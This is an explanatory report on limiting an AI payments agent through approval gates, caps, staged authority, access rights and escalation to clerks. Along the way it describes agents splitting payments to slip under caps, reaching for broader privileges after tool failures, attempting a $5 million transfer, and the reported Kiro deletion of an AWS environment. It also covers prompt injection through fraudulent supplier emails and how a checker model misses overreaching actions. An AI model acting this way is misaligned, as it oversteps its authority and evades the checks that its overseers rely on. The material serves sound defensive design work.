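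A gate strictly enforces its rules even when they are wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based gate, warns that a deterministic check can still be incorrect. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules and had to repair or reject 37% of the candidate rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy. The instruction to authenticate customers before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication. In a telephone company's policy, an instruction to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills, which would have blocked 47 of 49 legitimate requests.

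The researchers caught that last error by running the rules on recordings of earlier successful runs. The payments company could do the same with last month's invoices and count how many correct payments the gate would have refused. It could then add some invoices that the gate should refuse.

Some rules depend on facts that a simple gate can't evaluate, such as whether a supplier agreed by email to a part payment. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each change. This covers more kinds of rules, but the checker can make mistakes, and it made simulations take 74% longer on average in a reconstruction by Yu and colleagues. A company can use such a checker for judgements about wording and keep amounts, accounts and counts in the fixed policy.

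The most important caps should also be enforced as close to the money as possible. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends placing spending caps and lists of approved recipients near the wallet, so they still apply if the software coordinating the agent misbehaves. For the payments company, this means setting the cap at the bank as well as in its own gate, under an identity that only the agent uses.

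### How much the agent could lose

Suppose the company lets the agent make at most 20 payments a day to new or changed bank details, each of at most $5,000, and finds any wrong payment within two days. The most it can lose this way before someone stops the agent is

20 payments × $5,000 × 2 days = $200,000

This bound can be calculated without knowing the error rate because it holds even if all 40 payments are wrong, whether from a random error, a stable misunderstanding or a fraudster's email. Capping the number of payments matters as much as capping their size, because an agent can compound its own mistake. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes agents that make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions.

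The bound depends on exact definitions and on how quickly the company finds errors. If the count resets at midnight, a period of 48 hours can touch three calendar days, and the agent could make 60 payments worth $300,000. Counting over a rolling 24 hours prevents this. The company also has to define when an account stops being new. If one successful payment is enough, the agent could send $10 to a fraudster's account and then pay that account under the much higher limit for established suppliers. Requiring a clerk to confirm the account by telephone is safer. If finding an error takes five days instead of two, the bound rises to $500,000.

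The worst case above leaves out small errors on ordinary payments. If the agent overpays 1% of the company's 500,000 invoices a year by $50 each, the company loses $250,000, which is more than that worst case, without reaching a cap. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often agents break rules separately from how much harm each violation does, and a cap on payment size reduces only the harm per violation. The company still needs tests and regular checks to find frequent small errors.

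The sum also doesn't cover disclosing data, which has no natural dollar limit. In one of Wu and Gong's cases, an employee asks an assistant to read a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then to email a combined summary to an outside partner. Reading the documents is harmless, but the email discloses what is in the report. A filter that looked only for visible warning signs, such as financial keywords, caught 40% of the violations in the study. A check with complete records of who may see which document caught 88%, but few companies have such complete records. The payments company could instead stop the agent from sending attachments, or from emailing one supplier after reading another's file in the same run.

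Suppliers can lose money even when the company doesn't. A small supplier may be unable to pay its staff if the agent wrongly puts an invoice on hold. The cap itself can also cause delays. If 30 suppliers a day are due payments to new accounts and the agent may make only 20, then 50 payments will be waiting by the end of a working week unless clerks handle the rest.

### Fixed workflow, narrow tools or open choice

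The company can also limit the agent by giving it fewer decisions to make. In a fixed workflow, the model handles only single steps of a set procedure. For every invoice, the software might find the supplier, match the order, compare the totals and schedule the payment, while the model extracts the amount and reference number from the email. An approver can read this procedure in advance, and conventional tests can cover its branches. Even small models do well at simple, explicit steps. But the model can still misread an amount, and an invoice the programmer didn't foresee will stop the process or go down the wrong branch.

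An agent with a narrow set of tools chooses its own steps but can take only a few kinds of action. The payments agent might have eight tools, including ones for searching the register, reading orders, scheduling payments and asking suppliers questions. It can still ask which Northgate company sent an invoice, whereas a fixed workflow could ask only if someone had programmed the question. It can't change bank details, because it has no tool for that.

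Giving an agent fewer tools to choose from can also improve its performance. On AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 9.6% of tasks when it had to search through about 500 operations, and 14.3% when it had only the tools each task needed. Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate rose from 1.5% to 3.8%.

Narrowing the choice of tools explains only part of Gemini's gain. With the full set of tools and clearer descriptions, Gemini scored 12.8%, so removing the unneeded tools added only 1.5 points, not much more than the usual variation between runs. Removing them also required knowing in advance which tools each task needed, which is often impossible for a job with hundreds of possible tasks. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that restricting an agent by role didn't by itself make it better at following policy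 on a small customer-support task. Current models score far higher on AutomationBench, so the size of the gain may have changed.

The argument for letting an agent choose its own tools is that nobody can list in advance the tools an unforeseen problem will require. A disputed invoice may depend on a contract in a legal folder or a delivery record in the warehouse system, and an agent that can search everywhere is more likely to find it. But the company then has far more possible actions to list, test and restrict, and depends more heavily on the approval gate.

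These designs can work together. The payments company could use a fixed workflow for routine domestic invoices and a narrow agent for exceptions. It could let an agent with open choice investigate disputes using read-only tools, and have a clerk act on the findings. This would keep most of the benefit of open choice while limiting the actions that move money to a number small enough to check one by one.

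### How limits fail

Splitting a transaction can defeat a cap on its size. If the gate refuses a $12,000 payment because the limit is $5,000, the agent may schedule three payments of $4,000 instead. It may do this without intending to evade the rule, since paying in instalments is a reasonable way to settle a bill. The company should therefore also cap the total per invoice and per supplier. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, checks rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, including pending payments.

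Pending payments matter because several copies of an agent may run at once. If the limit is 20 payments, 19 have gone out, and two copies check the count at the same moment, both will pay and the total will reach 21. *Provable Authority* (2026) avoids this by reserving the money first. In its example, before an agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice, a ledger sets that amount aside in a single step so that no other payment can use the same allowance.

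Separate limits in separate systems can add up to more than anyone intended. Suppose the agent can send $5,000 by bank transfer, charge $5,000 to a company card and issue a $5,000 credit note. Each system enforces its own cap, but the agent can still give one supplier $15,000. The company needs a shared total that every system checks before acting.

The same problem arises when one agent hands work to another. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for building agents, subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first's so they can't both use it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so handing over work could increase the first agent's allowance. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the bug shows that the code enforcing a limit needs its own tests.

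Limits can also be too tight. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients named by the user or found in past transactions. The rule blocked every payment to an attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In a simulated workplace chat system, a stricter rule stopped all the remaining attacks, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

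Staff are unlikely to tolerate an agent like that. They may make the payments through a colleague's login, mark new accounts as established, or approve requests without reading them. The company would then have less control than before, despite its strict limits. It should track how many legitimate requests the gate refuses and how often staff complete the same work another way. If a limit mostly blocks correct payments, a more specific rule may work better than a higher cap.

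### Widening authority in stages

The joint guidance recommends a phased launch, in which the agent gains access and independence gradually and loses them after failures. The payments company could at first let the agent only propose payments, then let it make a few small payments to new or changed accounts.

| Stage | What the agent may do without approval | Most it could lose in two days |
|---|---|---|
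| 1 | Propose payments | $0 |
| 2 | Make 5 payments a day of up to $1,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | Make 20 payments a day of up to $1,000 | $40,000 |
| 4 | Make 20 payments a day of up to $5,000 | $200,000 |

After the first payments, the company raises either the number of payments or their size at each stage, but not both, so that if errors increase, it has a better idea why. Larger invoices may more often involve part deliveries or credit notes, so a good record on $1,000 payments is limited evidence that the agent will handle $5,000 ones correctly.

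Small caps also slow the collection of evidence. At five payments a day, the agent needs 60 working days to make 300, and by the rule of three, even 300 payments with no errors would show only that its error rate is probably below 1%. The company can collect evidence faster by having the agent propose a payment for every suitable invoice, including large ones, and comparing the proposals with clerks' decisions. The clerks should decide before they see the proposal, or they may just agree with it.

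Approving individual payments should not gradually widen the agent's authority. In *Provable Authority*, a manager can approve a payment above the agent's limit, but the same limit applies to the next request. Yu and colleagues go further by making each approval valid for only one attempt, so the agent needs a new approval to retry a failed payment. If clerks approve nearly every request of a certain kind, the company can consider raising the limit, but a named person should make that decision after recalculating the possible loss.

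The company should decide in advance which events will lower the agent's limits again. A payment to a wrong account might immediately return the agent to only proposing actions, while a model update might return it to stage 2 until it passes the tests again. The gate can apply the lower limits automatically, without waiting for a meeting.

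## How to set an agent's access rights across systems

An approval gate can check only the requests that pass through it. If the payments agent's login also works in the bank's portal, or lets the agent edit the records the gate relies on, the agent can get past the limits without breaking any of the gate's rules. The company therefore also has to decide which data the agent may read and change in each system.

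### Roles and the procedures behind them

Most companies grant access by job. An administrator defines a role such as "accounts clerk", attaches permissions to it and assigns people to it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, gave a formal description of this scheme. According to NIST, the US standards agency where they worked, a later version became an industry standard in 2004. In their notation, a person s may carry out a transaction t only if

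t ∈ TA(AR(s))

AR(s) is the role the person is using, and TA gives the transactions that role allows. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes their role instead of many separate permissions.

A transaction here means a specific procedure together with the data it uses. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank teller and an accounting supervisor who need the same read and write access to the same files. Their roles differ only in the procedure, because the teller runs a program that records deposits and the supervisor runs one that makes corrections.

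An agent has no fixed procedure for using its access rights. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) argues that role-based control assumes code running under a role will behave in the way the role was designed for, whereas an agent interprets the role anew with each plan. Suppose accounts clerks may edit supplier records so that they can correct telephone numbers. The same right lets them change bank account numbers, but they know what the right is for and would have to answer for misusing it. If the bank rejects a payment because the supplier's account has closed, an agent with that right might find another account number in an email and enter it in the supplier's record to get the payment through.

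Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents use more access than they need. Each of the 544 simulated tasks came with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes failed with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Six of the 11 models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but it was much more likely to do so after failures. It started with a broad tool in five tasks, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

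These models are now fairly old, but instructions gave only limited protection once tools began to fail, and real systems often fail temporarily.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, wrote that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended denying access by default, because someone will soon complain about a right an administrator forgot to grant, but a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed.

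Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent because the rights it needs depend on the steps it chooses. Wei and Xiong describe an agent that has to draft a report from approved records. It could do this on the company's own computers or send the records to an outside analysis service. The second plan requires permission to send the records out, even though the task can be done without it. The company has to decide which plans are acceptable before it can work out the smallest set of rights the agent needs.

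*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, which recipients and amounts it may enter, and how much data each tool returns. For example, the payments agent may need to read a supplier's record, but the register can return it without the owner's tax number.

Separation of duties divides a sensitive process among several people. David Clark and David Wilson set out the idea for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In purchasing, one person might approve the order, another record the delivery and a third authorise the payment, so they would have to collude to commit fraud. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static version, in which nobody who can initiate payments can authorise them, from a dynamic version, in which one person may do both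 jobs but not for the same payment.

Giving one agent all three purchasing jobs removes this protection, and using three agents restores only part of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that giving an action and its review to separate AI agents is a weaker safeguard than giving them to separate people. Toloka found that leading models often make the same mistake on the same task. Two agents that read the same forged email may also both treat it as genuine. Saltzer and Schroeder valued a second key because no single deception would then be enough. When a supplier's bank details change, the second key could be a clerk who phones the supplier on a number already on file.

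### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

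Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to keep them apart. He proposed replacing file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user could then have passed on only the rights they already had.

The payments agent has the same problem whenever it acts on a message. A fraudster who emails "our bank details have changed" has no access rights to the supplier register, but the agent may. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that get a model to treat text in an email or document as an instruction.

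The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance of May 2026 describes a fictional procurement agent. Its organisation gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. Because a trusted agent carried out each action, the audit log looks normal. Other privilege risks in the guidance include rights that grow beyond the agent's job, stolen keys, and attackers who impersonate an agent.

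### Identity, credentials and who decides

The company first has to choose whose identity the agent uses. If the agent logs in as the employee who made the request, it can't do anything the employee couldn't, but it also receives rights unrelated to the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a common access token for code repositories that gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository the user can access.

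If the agent has its own identity, the company can give it narrower rights and switch it off without locking out an employee. The joint guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and keys. A separate identity still leaves the agent open to the confused deputy problem. When an employee makes the request, the company can reduce this risk by allowing only actions that both the agent and the employee may take. This rule doesn't work for supplier emails, because suppliers have no rights in the company's systems. The agent needs its own rights to handle these emails, and the gate should treat them only as information.

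The next choice is how long the agent's credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, remain valid. A standing credential works until someone cancels it, which is simple, but anyone who steals it can use it until then. A short-lived one might last ten minutes and cover a single invoice. This limits how long a thief can use it, but the agent can still make a mistake within the ten minutes. If the agent can request a new token for any purpose, it has standing access in practice. With short-lived tokens, payments also stop if the service that issues them fails.

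The systems should also check the agent's rights at each action. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a customer support agent keeps using approvals it received at start-up, and an attacker exploits them to reach account functions that should require a new check. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about reusing the results of earlier checks.

Rights can also follow the role or the task. Role-based rights are easier to review because the administrator sets them once. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for roles because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the rights when it assigns the task. For a Northgate invoice, the agent might get the right to read Northgate's record and orders and to make one payment.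 But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that a request may be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may obtain overly broad rights. The company should also count wrongful refusals, as with payment caps.

Finally, each system can decide for itself whether to allow an agent's request, or one central service can decide for all of them. When systems decide separately, a restriction can get lost between them. In Wei and Xiong's example, an instruction to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that allows sending mail, and the mail system then checks only that the credential is valid. A central service can check requests to every system, and the joint guidance recommends using one to check each request. But it can't check requests that bypass it, so each system should also keep its own rules.

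These choices also determine how much an auditor can reconstruct later.

| Choice | What the audit log shows | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's identity | "M. Keller changed the bank details" | Whether Keller or the agent did it |
| Agent's own identity | "Payments agent changed the bank details" | Who asked for the change |
| Standing credential | The same key for months | Which job the key served, or whether a thief used it |
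| Short-lived credential | A new token for each job | Why the agent took that step |
| Rights per role | The role allowed the action | Whether this invoice required it |
| Rights per task | The task and the rights granted for it | Whether the software understood the task correctly |
| Each system decides | Four separate logs | How the entries fit together |
| Central service decides | One log of all its decisions | Anything done by another route |

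A log entry such as "payments agent, for M. Keller, invoice 4471" records which agent acted, on whose behalf and on which invoice. The agent should not have the right to edit the log.

### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose the agent has five write permissions in each of its four systems. That makes 20 permissions, which form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Of these, 40 lie within a single system and 150 span two systems. A reviewer who looks at one system at a time never sees those 150 pairs.

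One pair of write permissions is enough to cause a loss. For example, the manager of the supplier register lets the agent change bank details so that it can keep records up to date, and the manager of the bank portal lets it release payments. Both decisions look reasonable because both tasks are part of the agent's job, but together they let it send money to any account. A fifth system with five more write permissions would raise the number of pairs to 300.

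The company can avoid debating all 190 by writing down what each permitted action changes and relies on, then looking for actions that change something another action relies on.

| Permission | What it changes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Edit bank details | The supplier's account number | A message from the supplier |
| Create an order | The list of approved purchases | A request from staff |
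| Approve an invoice | The invoice's status | A matching order |
| Release a payment | The company's bank balance | The account number and the invoice's status |
| Edit inbox rules | Which messages staff see | Nothing |

The first and fourth rows form the pair already described. Three permissions in the table also combine to let the agent create an order, approve a matching invoice and release the payment. The agent could use the last permission in the table, which looks harmless, to hide a supplier's complaint or a warning from the bank.

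The review should include read permissions for sensitive data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that can read a database and send email can already leak the data. The review should also include rights to change other rights. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that to find out whether a user could ever access a file, one has to check whether the user can change the file's access list, and who can change that permission in turn. If the gate blocks payment until a clerk has confirmed an account, the agent must not be able to edit the field that records the confirmation.

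If an agent can both change a supplier's bank details and release payments to that supplier, the simplest fix is to remove one of the two rights. For example, the agent can propose new bank details for a clerk to confirm and enter. If the company wants the agent to keep both rights, it can use a dynamic rule that stops any identity that changed a supplier's details from releasing a payment to that supplier until a clerk has confirmed the account. This rule needs a central service or a shared record, because the register identifies who made the change and the bank identifies who is paying. A cap on payments to changed accounts limits the loss, but the agent still has both rights.

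Giving the two rights to different agents works only if the first agent can't direct the second. If the payment agent releases every payment the register agent requests, the register agent can still use both rights, which makes the payment agent a confused deputy.

Testers can check the agent's access rights without running the model. A script logs in to the isolated copy of the systems with the agent's credentials and tries each forbidden action and sequence of actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that evaluations examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. The agent might never use a dangerous pair of permissions in 10,000 runs, but the script would find that pair on its first run. The company should run the script again whenever a system adds a permission or a vendor changes one.

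### What companies report

Survey evidence suggests that few companies manage agents' access this carefully. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) produced for Cequence Security. Cequence sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits if buyers think the problem is common. Its *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the respondents as 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

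The 65% headline figure combines two answers. According to TechInformed, 29% of respondents reported an out-of-scope action with measurable impact, and 36% reported a near miss that someone caught in time. The first answer covered data exposure and financial, operational and reputational consequences, which the report doesn't break down by type or severity. The survey also counts each organisation once, even if it has dozens of agents and had only one near miss, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents exceed their scope.

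Just over a third of EMA's respondents knew of no such action. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 8% said their agents never exceeded their intended permissions. A gap this large suggests that the results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it.

EMA's questions about specific practices are probably more informative. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no unnecessary access, only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. About 34% checked authorisation when an agent attempted an action, and 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days. Credentials from many abandoned pilot projects still worked.

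### The AWS outage of December 2025

A December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows how hard it can be to separate an agent's choice from its access rights. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers, after engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran.

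The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* adds that employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes.

Amazon replied that a misconfigured role, not AI, caused the problem, and that any developer tool or manual action could cause the same one. The company said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". A spokesperson called the event brief in a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Amazon said the Financial Times's claim that a second event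 had affected AWS was "entirely false".

The newspaper and Amazon disagree about how important the event was, but their explanations are compatible. The role allowed the agent to delete the environment, and the newspaper reported that the agent chose to do so. Amazon's statement does not address the reported deletion. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, though most would probably have done so only as a last resort. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which is a form of separation of duties.

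### Whether access control is enough

Some researchers conclude from cases like this that companies should make harm impossible whatever the agent decides. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Wei and Xiong also put authorisation ahead of alignment. This position is strong because an agent doesn't gain access rights by becoming more capable or persuasive. A report from AWS itself also recommends setting security limits outside the agent, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*.

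Critics reply that agents can do much harm without exceeding their access rights. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes that access control usually ignores what an agent has already done, so it can block a type of action but not a harmful sequence of actions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) adds that an agent with legitimate access can still retrieve unnecessary data or act against the user's intent. In the AWS case, a narrower role or a second approver might have prevented the reported deletion. But some maintenance requires rebuilding an environment, and an agent with the correct role for that work could still do it at the wrong time.

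Wei and Xiong try to narrow this gap by granting agents permission for specific effects instead of access to tools. The payments agent could pay $4,800 once, to one account, for one invoice, and the systems would track what it had already done. This answers much of the objection about sequences. Wei and Xiong specify the design but do not measure how it works in live use.

This approach also needs someone to name the correct account before the agent starts. If three suppliers are called Northgate, working out which one sent the invoice is part of the agent's job. If the grant is based on the agent's answer, a wrong answer will authorise the wrong payment. Having a clerk identify the supplier instead would leave the agent with little to decide. Access control can remove every right the job doesn't need, including the right to edit bank details, but it can't prevent an incorrect payment when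 both the correct and incorrect payments are within the agent's rights and nothing in the records shows the difference.

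## When an agent should hand a case to a person

Access rights can't stop the payments agent from paying the wrong Northgate, so someone has to check doubtful invoices before they are paid. Escalation means that the agent passes a case to a person before acting on it. The company has to choose which cases to escalate, using a fixed rule, the agent's stated confidence, or a check by a separate program or model. These triggers catch different errors, and every escalated case takes up a clerk's time.

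### Fixed rules

Fixed rules select cases for a person to review based on facts in the company's records. They might cover any payment above $5,000, any payment to an account the company has never used, and any supplier whose bank details differ between two systems. The approval gate can apply these rules consistently, whether or not the agent has noticed anything unusual.

That independence matters because agents often continue past a warning sign. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair was sound, and the other contained a single reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two records that disagreed. An agent passed a pair only if it did the sound task and refused or asked about the other, so an agent that refused everything would have scored zero.

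The best model passed 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 28%. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after it had appeared in a tool result. Agents held back about as often on tasks that only asked for a report as on tasks that changed records, so higher stakes made little difference. Three models attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. The tests predate the models released in autumn 2026, but a program that compares two account numbers doesn't depend on the model.

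Fixed rules miss errors that look normal in the records, such as an ordinary amount paid to the established account of the wrong Northgate. They also miss any combination that nobody wrote a rule for. Because they select whole categories, they send many correct cases to people, including the first payment to every new supplier.

### The agent's stated confidence

The company could instead ask the agent how confident it is in each case and have a person review those where its confidence is low. Whether this works depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that it gets 80% of cases right when it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates if it reports higher confidence on its successes than on its failures.

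Suppose an agent gets 98% of invoices right and reports 98% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help choose which invoices a person should review, because in a day's 2,000 invoices the 40 wrong ones have the same score as the 1,960 correct ones. Now suppose it reports 70% on every correct invoice and 60% on every wrong one. It is poorly calibrated, but a clerk who reviewed every invoice scored below 65% would see exactly the 40 wrong ones.

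Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting cases into bins of similar confidence:

calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total, y_b is the share of successes in the bin and c_b is its average confidence. If an agent reports 90% confidence on half its cases and gets 80% of them right, and reports 60% on the rest and gets 60% right, it scores 1 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.95. The discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

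In a 15-model study, agents rated their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA's open-ended tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. For customer service, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists scores of 0.89 for calibration and 0.72 for discrimination. On GAIA, the discrimination scores on Princeton's *Benchmark* page range from 0.57 to 0.80, and the most accurate agent has the lowest score.

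A company can correct poor calibration itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model judge whether the model's software patches would work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of the patches worked. Rescaling its estimates against known results reduced the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one. But rescaling doesn't change how cases rank, so it can't improve discrimination, which ranged from only 0.51 to 0.64 for estimates made before or after the work. Estimates made partway through were hardly more useful. The models usually became less confident as the work went on, but their confidence fell about as much for patches that later worked as for those that failed.

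An agent's stated confidence therefore helps catch errors when the agent reports some doubt, but not when it reports high confidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a case from a test on 750 hospital records. A confused patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested it for infection. The correct answer was that the record lacked the data to decide. Thirteen of 16 systems gave a firm answer anyway, some with 100% confidence. Running a system again seldom helped, because it usually repeated its wrong answer.

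Signals from inside the model may work better for a company that can read them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that these signals separated successes from failures better than the probabilities of the output text did in all nine combinations of model and test environment.

### A separate check

A check run outside the agent can catch errors that the agent makes with high confidence. The simplest is an ordinary program that recalculates the invoice total or looks for an earlier payment with the same reference number. It is predictable and takes little compute, but it covers only the comparisons its programmer included. A second model can assess a wider range of cases, but it will sometimes get them wrong.

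Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for such a model, which reviews actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast filter checks each action that could do damage, and a slower stage with written reasoning reviews any action the filter stops.

| Set-up | Harmless actions stopped | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
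| Filter, then slower check | 0.4% | 17% |

The right-hand column covers only 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, so 17% means about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user said earlier as permission.

Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from the checker so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't influence it. It also withholds tool results, which may contain an attacker's instructions. Without those results, the checker can't distinguish a reference number the agent looked up from one it made up. A payment checker would need to make that distinction, so it should independently look up the supplier's account in the register.

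A second model may also share the first one's mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models in advance whether a patch would succeed, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Asking the models to look for faults reduced agreement to 44% and raised the share of correct agreements to 38%. In one example, a model gave an 85% chance of success to a patch that failed. When asked to look for faults, it lowered its estimate to 25% because it found that the program would still leave the new field out of its output.

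### Whether agents ask for help

An agent may also ask a question on its own initiative. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding and database tasks in which three to five necessary facts were missing, ambiguous or contradictory. A simulated colleague answered any question that addressed one of these gaps. Four leading models solved 67–91% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when given all the facts at the start, but 1–39% when they had to ask.

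Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original paper, scored 38.3%. The scores apparently still allow three attempts at each task. A payments agent has only one attempt at each payment, so its results would be lower.

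Other tests from autumn 2026 differ on how often agents ask, even for the same model. GPT-6 Astra raised about 84% of the points that needed clarification in the business requests of *FDE-Bench* (2026). *PersonaCUABench* (2026) simulates different kinds of computer user, who most often left requirements unsaid in information tasks. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in only 23% of those tasks, though this was more than any other model there. Of all the questions in that test, 53% were about something the user had already stated and 24% about something the user had omitted.

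Agents also need to ask at the right time. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the request. Most gaps become visible only after work begins. Yet in *OR-License* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation work for clients, agents asked 87–98% of their questions at the start. The payments agent might ask which Northgate a manager means, then say nothing when it later finds two bank accounts.

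Agents also have trouble telling which facts matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning delivery routes. Another party held facts missing from the records, for example that one driver had to return by ten o'clock. The team paired facts that changed the best plan with similar ones that didn't. Agents uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of those that made no difference. Their first plans were unworkable on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start.

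Given these results, an agent's questions are a useful addition to the other triggers but a poor replacement for them. For instance, a fixed rule should send conflicting bank details to a clerk even if the agent would probably have asked about them.

### How many cases reach a person

Suppose the payments agent gets 2% of its 2,000 daily invoices wrong, which is 40 errors. A trigger catches 70% of the errors and also selects 5% of the correct invoices. Clerks then receive

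0.70 × 40 + 0.05 × 1,960 = 28 + 98 = 126 cases a day

Only 22% of the 126 invoices that clerks review contain real errors, and another 12 errors never reach a clerk. At four minutes each, the reviews take 8.4 hours. A random sample of the same size would take just as long to review and would contain two or three errors.

If the trigger produces a score, the company can catch more errors by moving the threshold, but people will then have more invoices to review. The table shows the effect, assuming that the scores for correct and wrong invoices follow two bell curves of equal width.

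| Errors caught | Correct invoices selected | Cases a day | Errors missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5% | 49 | 20 | 3.3 hours |
| 70% | 5% | 126 | 12 | 8.4 hours |
| 90% | 19% | 408 | 4 | 27.2 hours |
| 95% | 30% | 626 | 2 | 41.7 hours |

Each further error takes longer to find. Raising the share of errors found from 50% to 70% takes about 40 minutes of extra review per error, while going from 90% to 95% takes more than seven hours. If a clerk costs $40 an hour, those last errors cost about $290 each to find. That is worth spending to stop a $5,000 payment to a fraudster but not a $50 overcharge, so the company might set a stricter threshold for large payments than for small ones.

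The trigger in this example is very good, with a discrimination score of about 0.94 under the same assumption. A trigger with a score of 0.72, like GPT-5.5's stated confidence on customer-service tasks, would have to select 38% of correct invoices to catch 70% of the errors. Clerks would receive about 770 cases a day and need more than 51 hours to review them.

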